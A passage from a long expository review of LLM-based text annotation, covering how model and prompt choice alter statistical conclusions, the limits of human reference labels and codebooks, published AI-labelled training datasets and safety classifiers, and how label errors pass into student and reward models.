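Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and those from the smallest in about half. With random labels (last row), the analysis missed nearly every real difference but found a false one only 8% of the time, close to the 5% that the significance test allows by design. With GPT-4o's labels, it found a false one about a quarter of the time. Errors spread evenly across both groups would not produce so many false differences, so many of GPT-4o's errors must have fallen more heavily on one group.

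Some of these wrong conclusions reflect only a small change in the evidence. If a difference has a p-value of 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with LLM labels, the conclusion moves from "no difference" to "difference" and counts as an error. False positives were most common, at close to 70%, where the p-value from the human labels was near 0.05. But the risk stayed high for p-values far from the threshold, and a reversed difference requires two significant results in opposite directions, so a small shift across the threshold can't produce one.

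The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65%, with some models, for classifying ideology, factual accuracy or the framing of an issue. More accurate labels tended to lower the risk, but did not guarantee a low one. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.96 still had a risk of 16%, and on another, a combination with an F1 of 0.93 had a risk of 50%. Even when the LLM labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average for GPT-4o and by 77% for the smallest Llama model.

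These are models from 2024 and 2025, and Baumann and colleagues limited each answer to 20 tokens, which leaves no room to reason before choosing a label. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns: going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut Llama's risk by 13.6 points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by another 5. Newer models may well do better than 31%, but nobody should assume so from their accuracy alone. (The researchers also tested ways of correcting the estimates with a sample of human labels, which reduced false positives but hid more real differences.)

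### Why the prompt matters little on average and a lot in one study

Baumann and colleagues report that the prompt explains less than 1% of the variation in risk, but that a researcher who chose among the models and prompts could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference.

The 1% comes from a regression that predicts wrong conclusions from the task, the model, the F1 score and two features of the prompt. Together, these predictors explain only 15% of the total variation. Of that explained variation, including worked examples in the prompt accounts for 0.1%, detailed wording for 0.01% and the F1 score for 7.7%. Baumann and colleagues point out that the F1 score's share includes some of the prompt's influence, because a better prompt lowers the risk of a wrong conclusion largely by raising that score.

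Two prompts can have the same average risk of a wrong conclusion and still lead to different conclusions about individual hypotheses. Suppose prompt A leads to a wrong conclusion about hypothesis 1 and a right one about hypothesis 2, and prompt B does the reverse. Both have a risk of 50%, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who cares only about hypothesis 1 can get either conclusion by choosing the prompt.

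The 94.4% is the share of hypotheses for which at least one of 90 to 126 combinations of model and prompt gives a false positive. With that many combinations, a high figure is almost guaranteed. If each had only a 5% chance of a false positive, independently of the others, 90 of them would produce at least one 99% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{90}$). When Baumann and colleagues kept only the seven best models, the figure dropped to 69.7%. That left 35 or more combinations, each wrong about a quarter of the time, so the figure would have been almost 100% if their errors were independent. Good models therefore tend to give false positives on the same hypotheses, and for about 30% of the hypotheses none of them gave one.

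Baumann and colleagues' count varies the model along with the prompt and includes models with only a billion parameters, so it doesn't establish the claim in their summary that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make almost anything significant. It does show why a published result from one model and one prompt is hard to trust unless the researchers fixed both in advance.

### Texts that divide people

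All of these error rates treat the human labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean questioned this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using 14 political science studies. They took 100 texts from each and asked one yes/no question per study, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. The three of them, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled the texts themselves. Thirteen LLMs, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. The human coders did not practise on the tasks or discuss difficult cases, since that would have given them information the LLMs lacked.

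In the seven studies where the three people agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. So recent LLMs agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a team that had trained together would probably have agreed more, which makes this a lower standard than it may seem.

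They also looked at which texts produced the disagreements. For each text, they set one person aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable studies, the LLMs matched the person set aside on 89% of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% of those where they disagreed. Two models picked at random would differ on about 7.5% of the texts that all three people labelled alike, and on 25% of those the people labelled differently.

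Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label texts from two of the studies, to see whether expertise would settle the contested cases. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the LLMs agreed most, and 60% of the time on texts where the LLMs agreed least. With two possible labels, 60% isn't far above chance. The test covered only 20 texts per study, but it suggests that expertise doesn't remove the ambiguity. The 165 crowd workers also disagreed more on the contested texts, and their labels matched the three coders' labels less closely than the LLMs' labels did.

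For most of the models tested, changing the prompt also changed labels more often on texts that human annotators disagreed about. The researchers wrote 64 prompts per study by including or leaving out six components, such as the definition, the classification rules and an assigned role, and ran them on seven open models. In the more reliable studies, GPT-OSS-20B would give different labels under two randomly chosen prompts on about 4% of the texts that people agreed on and 16.5% of the texts they disagreed on. Only Mistral 7B did not show this pattern. Many of the labels that change with the prompt are therefore on texts that a second person might also have labeled differently.

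When two careful people would label a text differently, it is hard to call an LLM wrong for giving the same label as one of them. This only partly weakens the figures from Baumann and colleagues, because they removed texts on which annotators disagreed. That excluded most of the contested texts from tasks with several annotators, but more than a dozen of the 37 tasks had only one human label per text, so their contested texts remained.

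The study by Baumann and colleagues most needs a second team of human annotators. If two human teams labelled the same texts independently and reached different conclusions on 25% of the hypotheses, an LLM's 31% would look ordinary, but if they differed on only 5%, it would look alarming. The study compared the LLMs with random labels and random conclusions, which doesn't show how often two human teams would differ.

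They report that agreement among human annotators did not predict how risky a task was for LLMs, which seems to conflict with the finding that people and LLMs have trouble with the same texts. But they measured agreement after removing the disputed texts. By then it was perfect in all but five of the tasks for which they could calculate it, so agreement varied too little for the test to have much chance of finding a relationship.

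### Equal agreement, different direction

Nakamura and colleagues measured how often annotators agree, not which way they err when they disagree. An LLM could agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still flag many more posts as hateful. Suppose two people disagree on 400 of 1,000 borderline posts, and each flags 200 that the other passes, so their totals are the same. If an LLM also disagrees with each of them on 400 posts, but flags 350 that the person passed and passes only 50 that the person flagged, it would report 300 more hateful posts than either person.

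Kotte's small models similarly moved tweets opposing abortion towards "none". If borderline posts are more common in one group than in another, a consistent bias in labelling them creates a false difference between the groups. The two large studies are therefore compatible, because LLMs can match people on average agreement and still distort a comparison. Detecting this distortion requires checking the errors separately within each group. For texts that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of estimates instead of forcing a label.

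### Human labels and the layout of the screen

Human labels are also an imperfect standard because they depend on how the task is set up. Reiter and colleagues took their human labels for comparison from *Annotation Sensitivity*, an experiment in which Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five screen layouts. Every layout used the same definitions and 3,000 tweets, and each tweet received three labels per layout. The table shows the percentage of labels in each category.

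| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

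Annotators applied the fewest labels of either kind when both categories were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design. In the two layouts where annotators went through all the tweets twice, each category received fewer labels when it came second, perhaps because the annotators were tired by then. Kern and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which annotators called 46.6% of tweets hateful when the question about hate speech came first and 39.3% when it came second.

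An LLM that labelled 33% of these tweets as hate speech would almost match the human annotators' rate under one layout but exceed it by six points under another. Individual labels vary even more than these totals. When Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet, agreement on hate speech between any two layouts was only 0.48 to 0.60 (Krippendorff's alpha). Layout accounts for only part of this disagreement, since different people worked on each layout and a majority of three labels is unstable. No layout was run twice, so the study can't show how much two groups would differ under the same layout.

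The screen layout may do little harm to a comparison between groups. If everyone labels all the texts with the same layout, the totals for both groups shift together and the difference between them can stay about the same. The comparison can mislead if the layout affects the groups differently, or if it sets last year's labels against this year's and the screen was redesigned in between.

### Errors that come from the codebook

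Annotators can also agree perfectly and all be wrong for the study's purpose. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish mistakes in applying a definition from mistakes in the definition itself. They compare four published codebooks for protests. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes strikes and events where protesters are violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violence by protesters. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows would correctly be labelled a protest under the Consortium's definition but not under ACLED's.

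If a political scientist studying peaceful protest asks annotators to mark protests without specifying peaceful ones, both humans and LLMs might include riots. A region with more riots will then appear to have more peaceful protest than it does. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that a more accurate LLM doesn't fix this and only narrows the margin of error around the wrong estimate. Human labels don't fix it either if they come from the same incomplete codebook. Research assistants used to provide some protection because they would ask whether a strike counts, whereas an LLM usually just returns a label.

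Their argument covers only concepts that have a right answer once the codebook is complete, not inherently subjective ones. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one of their codebooks, used to separate political from military content in advice to US presidents during the Cold War, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 agreement with the coders. The coders had written the new rules themselves and were labelling the same texts again, so the rise in their agreement may overstate the benefit. The LLMs had no such advantage, although the two weakest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

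Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, turn this kind of revision into a procedure. They run an LLM with the original codebook, find the categories it most often gets wrong, and read five to ten texts from each pattern of errors. They then check the labels for each text against the written rules. If the rules clearly support the human label, the LLM made the error. If they support the LLM's label, or if near-identical texts have different human labels, the reference labels are at fault. If the rules are vague or contradict each other, the codebook needs repair. If only a new decision about the concept could settle the case, Tai and Li leave it to experts in the subject. They fix only the codebook defects, then test the new version on texts they have not used before.

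One of Tai and Li's two codebooks sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. With the original version, Llama 3.3 70B recognised only 42% of the reports labelled "other" and classified another 30% as assassinations. These errors came largely from the codebook's wording. It defined "other" mainly as whatever fits nowhere else, and it instructed annotators to choose "assassination" when a body was found with bullet wounds, even without any sign that the killers had targeted that particular victim. After Tai and Li revised both entries, the F1 score for "other" on new texts rose from 0.43 to 0.54. The score for riots rose from 0.73 to 0.77, although they had not changed that entry.

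The model also found fewer than half of the government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li did not revise the codebook for this category because the human labels were inconsistent. Annotators had labeled some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses as attacks on civilians and nearly identical reports as attacks on armed groups. Revising the rules until the LLM matched those labels would have raised its score without improving the measurement.

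The other codebook sorts politicians' statements after European summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or only describe. One rule treated statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed statements about the future to count as giving credit. Resolving the conflict raised the F1 score for sharing credit from 0.59 to 0.65. The original coders had reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original coders evidently knew things that the document leaves out, and an LLM also has only the document.

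A codebook revision that helps one model may not help another. Tai and Li used Llama to develop their revisions to the Pakistani codebook, and these also helped Google's Gemma 4 31B. On the European statements, a revision based on Gemma's errors raised Gemma's score for sharing credit by 0.04 but lowered Llama's by 0.03, and Llama's average over all four categories fell by 0.035. A clearer rule should help both models, so this revision may have corrected for Gemma's tendencies more than it clarified the concept.

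The audit covers only two codebooks and a handful of texts per error pattern, which is too little to estimate what share of LLM errors are really codebook errors. A higher F1 score means only that the LLM reproduces the existing human labels more closely, and doesn't prove that the new wording measures the concept better. As a stronger test, Tai and Li suggest giving the old and new codebooks to people who had no part in writing either and comparing how consistently they apply each.

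## What developers have published about AI-labelled training data

Some developers who train models on LLM labels have published how they did it. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early case. Four other cases are UltraFeedback and Nectar, which are public sets of AI preference labels; FineWeb-Edu, a public set of web pages for pretraining; and WildGuard, a safety classifier. The annotators in all five cases are now old models, but later projects still copy the methods and sometimes the prompts.

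| Case | LLM annotator | Labels | What the developers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | A pretrained language model | 182,831 choices between two answers | A reward model, then a chatbot |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | Scores for 255,864 answers, giving 340,025 pairs | The reward model UltraRM |
| Nectar (2023) | GPT-4 | Rankings of seven answers to each of 183,000 prompts, giving 3.8 million pairs | The chatbot Starling-7B |
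| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Llama 3 70B | Scores for 460,000 web pages | A classifier that filtered 15 trillion tokens |
| WildGuard (2024) | GPT-4 | Three labels for each of 35,642 prompts with answers | A safety classifier |

### Sixteen principles for choosing an answer

To train a harmless chatbot, developers need many comparisons showing which of two answers is less harmful. Anthropic's researchers had previously paid crowd workers to make them. In *Constitutional AI*, they still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, but a language model made all the comparisons for harmlessness.

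They first had a chatbot answer each provocative request twice. The labelling prompt contained some worked examples, the conversation, one principle, and the two answers marked (A) and (B), and it ended with "The answer is:". The researchers took the probabilities that the annotator gave to the two options and scaled them to add up to 1:

$$t_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If A has a probability of 0.45 and B has 0.30, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4, which are the same probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The reward model learned to reproduce these targets, and this worked much better than recording only the winner. But it also means that rewording the prompt can change the training data even when every choice stays the same.

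In another version, the annotator reasoned before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited every target to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a near-certain choice and a mild preference of 0.65 both became 0.6.

For each comparison, the researchers drew one of 16 principles at random. They published the whole list, which they describe as fairly ad hoc. One principle is to choose the answer "least likely to offend a socially-aware audience", and another is to choose the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The principles differ in substance as well as wording, so a careful person could apply two of them to the same pair and choose differently. The researchers thought that mixing principles made the reward model more robust than using a single one, but this was a qualitative impression.

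The researchers also rewrote some principles because chatbots trained for too long had become harsh or had added stock reassurances to most of their answers. They told the annotator to avoid over-reactive or accusatory answers, and the chatbot's behaviour seemed to improve. This suggests that the wording of a labelling prompt can affect the trained model, but the observation was informal, and the new principles changed the instructions instead of paraphrasing them.

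Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, explains how instructions to human annotators can change the question they are answering. If annotators are asked which answer best fits company policy, they are being told to apply the developer's view. If they are asked whether most people would find an answer offensive, they are providing evidence about the public. If they are asked whether the system should be able to produce the answer at all, they have a say in the decision. An LLM could reasonably answer these three questions differently too.

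In describing the labelling step, Anthropic doesn't mention showing each pair of answers in both orders. Both answers came from the same chatbot, so if they were assigned to (A) and (B) at random, position bias would have made the labels noisier without favouring any particular kind of answer.

### Scores and rankings from GPT-4

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The labelling prompt contained a definition of each score, all four answers, and an instruction to give a reason with each score. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average score counted as the preferred one.

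The size of the difference matters as well as the winner. UltraRM was trained to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer to instruction $x$, $y_c$ is the preferred answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ grows with the gap between GPT-4's scores, so a labelling prompt that widens some gaps more than others changes the training even if GPT-4 still prefers the same answers. The training data for the main version of UltraRM also included about 410,000 comparisons from human preference datasets, so GPT-4 labelled 45% of the pairs.

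Cui and colleagues put all four answers in one prompt to keep GPT-4's standard consistent, but this also puts the answers in an order. None of the four techniques they list for improving the labels deals with order, although they found position bias in SteamSHP, an earlier reward model that reads two answers together. SteamSHP agreed with one set of human preferences 72.0% of the time when the preferred answer came first and 38.8% when it came second. Cui and colleagues averaged SteamSHP's results over both orders when they compared it with UltraRM.

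Nectar's developers found that GPT-4 had a position bias towards answers near the start of the list, and they developed a method to work around it, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. A ranking of seven answers yields 21 pairs, six of which include the answer listed first, so if GPT-4 ranks that answer too high, several pairs can be wrong. In *Are You Sure?* (2024), researchers also had an LLM rank seven answers and repeated the rankings to check their consistency, though repetition alone can miss position bias.

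Argilla, which makes labelling software, has a tutorial on relabelling a public preference set that uses a short function to shuffle each pair of answers and record their order before the LLM sees them. This doesn't correct any individual label, but it stops position bias from consistently favouring whichever answer the dataset lists first. Lee and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both orders, which corrects for position within each pair but needs two requests instead of one.

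The UltraFeedback method is still in use. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an LLM judge scores answers from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects, but sees each answer separately. This prevents the order of the answers from affecting the scores, but also removes the direct comparison that Cui and colleagues thought kept scores consistent.

Scoring separate aspects may also reduce the influence of formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared several preference datasets and found that GPT-4 usually favoured features such as lists and bold text more than people did. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. These biases were weaker in UltraFeedback, the only dataset of those compared in which the annotator scored separate aspects first. But the datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the scoring method may not fully explain the difference.

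### One prompt for choosing web pages

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb, a larger collection of web text. Its researchers explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that Llama 3 70B scored each sampled page from 0 to 5, adding a point for each condition the page met. A page earned the first point for containing some basic information on an educational topic, and the third for being suitable for school use and introducing key concepts from the curriculum.

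The researchers trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and tested it on the other 50,000. They then used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. At this threshold, the classifier reproduced Llama's scores on the test pages with an F1 score of 82%, which does not measure whether the pages were educational.

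The researchers tried several prompt formats and found that adding up points worked best. They told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. They deliberately used the wording of the labelling prompt to choose the text used to train later language models.

To test the filter, the developers trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters each, one on text from FineWeb and the other on the filtered text from FineWeb-Edu. Training on the filtered text raised accuracy on a set of science questions from 46% to 57%. It also made the model better at predicting research papers but worse at predicting Reddit posts. The filtered text contained more about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. The comparison shows the effect of filtering with this prompt, but not how a different prompt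 would change that effect.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had three master's students score each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those from Llama 3.1 70B. With a threshold of 3, a difference of that size could exclude many pages. But the researchers had chosen pages whose classifier scores changed most when an LLM rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

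Other developers have reused the prompt. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes using it with Llama 3.3 70B to score 500,000 documents for a German corpus. The paper also reports trying models from Alibaba and Google as annotators, whose scores had different distributions. With a fixed threshold, such differences change how much text is kept.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) changed the FineWeb researchers' prompt only by adding information about the language. The prompt still asks whether a page would be useful "from primary school to grade school levels", although the two terms mean nearly the same thing and the FineWeb researchers had meant to include middle school. The slip may not affect the scores, but if it does, reusing the prompt carries the effect into further datasets.

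*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the annotator model, its prompt and the prompt's language for a Romanian corpus. The developers had scored only 50 of these texts by hand. The other 50 were translated pages from FineWeb-Edu that kept their original scores from a classifier trained on Llama 3's labels, so the test partly rewarded agreement with Llama 3.

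### Safety labels and their reuse

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 examples, about 87% of them synthetic. For the examples with answers, LLMs wrote both refusals and compliant answers. GPT-4 then labelled whether the request was harmful and whether the answer was harmful or a refusal, with a separate label for each question, and the researchers moved examples whose labels didn't match the intended ones. OpenAI's Moderation API, itself a classifier, labelled a group of 1,888 real user requests.

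Human annotators checked 500 of the examples GPT-4 labelled for WildGuard. Their majority labels matched GPT-4's on 92% of the requests, 82% of the judgments about harmful answers and 95% of the judgments about refusals. If the 82% holds for all 35,642 examples with answers, most annotators would reject the harm label on about 6,400 answers. Some of these are probably disputed cases rather than clear mistakes, since annotators agreed with each other only moderately about harmful answers in WildGuard's separate test set.

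The agreement rates don't show whether GPT-4 was too strict or too lenient. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many texts as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. These tendencies persisted across datasets and prompts.

People who reuse a dataset may also misunderstand where its labels came from. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier trained on WildGuard's data, calls the original labels human-annotated, contradicting the account by Rao and colleagues. GLiGuard's developers then had GPT-4.1 add further labels. When a request or answer was already labelled unsafe, GPT-4.1 was given that label and had to choose one of 14 categories of harm. Examples labelled safe were automatically marked benign. GPT-4.1 therefore could not correct errors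 in the original labels. Harmful requests wrongly labelled safe stayed benign, and harmless requests wrongly labelled unsafe were assigned a specific category of harm.

More recent classifiers use LLMs at several stages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers labelled individual tokens so that a classifier could detect harm while an answer was still being written. They had a model continue each unsafe answer several times from a given token, and used another version of Qwen3Guard to judge the completed answers. Because a harmless opening can still lead to a harmful answer, an LLM judge also assessed the text up to that token. The researchers then gave the first token found to be unsafe, and every token after it, the label of the whole answer. One version of the classifier therefore helped label another's training data and could pass on its errors.

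For *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), one model wrote labels with reasons, and a more capable model removed poor examples. *DreamGuard* (2026), a safety monitor for AI agents, used human reviewers as well as a model. Where existing data lacked reliable labels, GPT-5.1 proposed which step in a task was the first dangerous one. Two people independently reviewed each proposal, and the team resolved any disagreements.

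### What the published documents leave out

Public information about safety classifiers varies widely. *TRACE*, a safety benchmark published in August 2026, lists the training data of the classifiers it tests. The table gives some examples.

| Safety classifier | Year | Training data | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 2023 | Public and in-house | 13,997 |
| ShieldGemma | 2024 | Public and in-house | 10,500 |
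| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | In-house | Not listed |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 2025 | In-house | Not listed |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | In-house | 1.19 million |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | Public and in-house | 2.80 million |

When a developer describes labels only as "in-house", readers can't tell whether people or LLMs assigned them. Knowing the number of labels doesn't tell readers what the labelling prompt was. Coyne found that technical reports often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers selected and instructed human annotators as they did. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes using a strong model throughout the later stages of training to write answers, compare them and check results. LLM labels are therefore an established part of training, but these sources don't show what share of current commercial models' training data these labels provide.

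Readers can't tell from a description of one labelling prompt, even a complete one, how much another wording would have changed the trained model. To find out, developers would have to relabel the same texts with a second wording, train another model in the same way and compare the two. They would also have to repeat the training with the original labels to measure how much the results vary by chance. For FineWeb-Edu, this would mean scoring 460,000 pages again, retraining the classifier, filtering 15 trillion tokens and training more language models. The filtering alone took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

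Cui and colleagues came closest to such a comparison. They trained one version of UltraRM on GPT-4's scores for the four aspects and another on overall scores that GPT-4 gave to each answer separately. On average across four datasets, the first version matched human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. But the labelling prompts differed in the question and the number of answers shown. More than half of the training pairs also came from the same human datasets, which would tend to make the two reward models more alike.

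## What label errors do to a model trained on them

Comparing two prompts by training a model on the labels from each is expensive, but part of the result can be predicted from how training works. A student model can average out random errors, but it learns errors that correlate with a recognisable feature of the text, and later stages of training can then make those errors worse.

### A student learns the annotator's probabilities

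Developers usually train a classifier by minimising cross-entropy. The penalty for each text is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gave to the label in the training data. Suppose 100 posts look alike to the student, and the annotator called 70 of them hateful. If the student gives each post a probability $q$ of being hateful, the total penalty is

$$-70\log q - 30\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. The student therefore learns 70%, however many of the posts really are hateful.

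Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split the student's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

$P$ stands for the true probabilities, $P_S$ for the annotator's and $\hat{P}$ for the student's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The part with $P$ and $P_S$ is the annotator's distance from the truth. The rest is estimation error, because the student is trained on a limited number of labels.

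Take a kind of post that is truly hateful 10% of the time but that the annotator labels hateful 40% of the time. The annotator's distance from the truth is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} \approx 0.226$$

With $n$ labels for posts of this kind, the estimation error is about $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 for 100 labels and 0.00005 for 10,000. Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the total only from 0.231 to 0.226. The split is approximate and assumes that the student is flexible enough to reproduce the annotator's probabilities. Lu and Smith use the split to explain why their own classifiers soon stopped improving as they added LLM labels.

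Labelling the same texts again helps even less, because one model's repeated judgments are not independent, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) stresses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a standard formula for human raters who work under shared conditions, in which $n$ labels with correlation $\rho$ carry as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. By this formula, if ten runs of an LLM annotator had a correlation of 0.8, they would carry as much information as about 1.2 independent labels.

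### The same number of errors in different places

In the forum example, prompt B missed 50 of 1,000 hateful posts and flagged 900 of 9,000 harmless ones. What a student model learns from these labels depends on which posts were mislabeled.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a version of the prevalence formula for a single text. If $\eta$ is the true probability that the text is hateful, and $a$ and $b$ are the annotator's false alarm and false benign rates on texts like it, the probability of a hateful label is

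$$\bar{\eta} = (1-b)\,\eta + a\,(1-\eta)$$

If prompt B's errors fall at random, $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 5% for every post. An ideal student learns that the probability of a hateful label is 95% for clearly hateful posts and 10% for clearly harmless ones. If it flags every post above 50%, it flags exactly the 1,000 hateful posts. Prompt B flagged 1,850, so the student is more accurate than the annotator that labeled its training data.

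The table compares this with two cases in which all the false alarms fall on posts that quote slurs to object to them. In every row, the 50 misses are random and the labels agree with the reference labels on 90.5% of the posts.

| Where the 900 false alarms fall | Hateful labels in that group | Harmless posts the student flags |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 harmless posts | 10% | 0 |
| 2,000 posts quoting slurs | 45% | 0 |
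| 1,000 posts quoting slurs | 90% | 1,000 |

In the last row, the student flags every post that quotes a slur, including the 100 that prompt B had passed, so it makes more false alarms than its teacher. This happens when the annotator is wrong about most of the texts in a group the student can recognise. With 900 false alarms, that means a group of fewer than 1,800 posts. A real student, with limited data, would already make some mistakes when the annotator is wrong about 45% of the group.

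*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy on a set of science questions. The errors in one set came from a weaker classifier that used only some of the features available to the student, the model trained on the labels, so the student could reproduce them exactly. The errors in the other set were random flips. Students trained on the randomly flipped labels became much more accurate than their labels, while those trained on the weaker classifier's labels hardly improved on them. The latter students also agreed with their labels more often than the labels were right, which means they had learned the mistakes. In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest texts, and students learned these errors much faster than a weak model's ordinary ones.

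The researchers also added a sentence to each text stating the weak model's label. Students had previously closed about 20% of the gap between the weak model and a student trained on correct labels. With the sentence added, they closed only 0.2%, because the weak model's errors had become easy to predict and therefore easy to learn.

Random errors also do some harm. Prompt B's two error rates differ, so for ambiguous posts the student's 50% threshold corresponds to a true probability of 47%. Menon and colleagues prove that if the two rates are equal for each text and below one half, the 50% threshold stays in place but other thresholds move. In the forum example, a platform that sent every post scoring above 5% to a human moderator would send all 10,000, because even clearly harmless posts score 10%. The student's average probability would also be 18.5%, the same wrong estimate of prevalence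 that prompt B gave.

### Where errors from prompts are likely to fall

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, 2022) shows that with two categories and errors spread evenly over all texts, the best possible classifier is unaffected until half the examples are noisy. When the errors are concentrated near the boundary between the categories, even a small number can reduce accuracy. This is a concern for labelling prompts because the verdicts that changed when Yorke switched criteria were mostly the closer calls. If a frame shifts the labels of borderline posts in one direction, the student model's boundary will shift too.

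Evenly spread errors also seem to be rare. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) use a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* to argue that label errors in real datasets are unlikely to be independent of the input's features. The prompt can change the kind of error as well as the number. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examines LLM labels for names in text, such as those of people and places. On one dataset, different prompts produced very different mixtures of missed names and miscategorized names. On another, which had only two categories, most errors were missed names with every prompt variant.

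A better training method can't in general solve the problem if it has only the noisy labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that without correct labels or strong assumptions, the worst-case error has a floor proportional to the average noise rate. In the forum example, nothing in prompt B's labels distinguishes 1,000 harmless quotations, nearly all flagged, from 1,000 hateful posts.

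A student model tends to inherit its teacher's errors, but its pretraining may help it avoid some of them. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for simple mathematical models that a student can learn the easy features of a task from a weaker teacher and draw on its own pretraining for features the teacher can't capture. A student that can already distinguish an insult from a quotation may therefore avoid some of prompt B's errors.

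### Position bias in a reward model

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The margin is the difference between the two scores, $r_A - r_B$. A margin of 0 means a 50% probability that A is preferred to B, and a margin of 1 means 73.1%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the preference labels as closely as possible. When the labels come from an LLM judge, the scores approximate the judge's preferences, which stand in for human preferences.

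Suppose A is better by a margin of 1, and the judge adds a position bias of 1 to whichever answer comes first. With A first, the judge prefers it with probability $\sigma(1+1)$, or 88.1%. With A second, the probability is $\sigma(1-1)$, or 50%. If the order is random, the labels favour A 69.0% of the time, and the reward model learns a margin of

$$\ln\frac{0.690}{0.310} \approx 0.80$$

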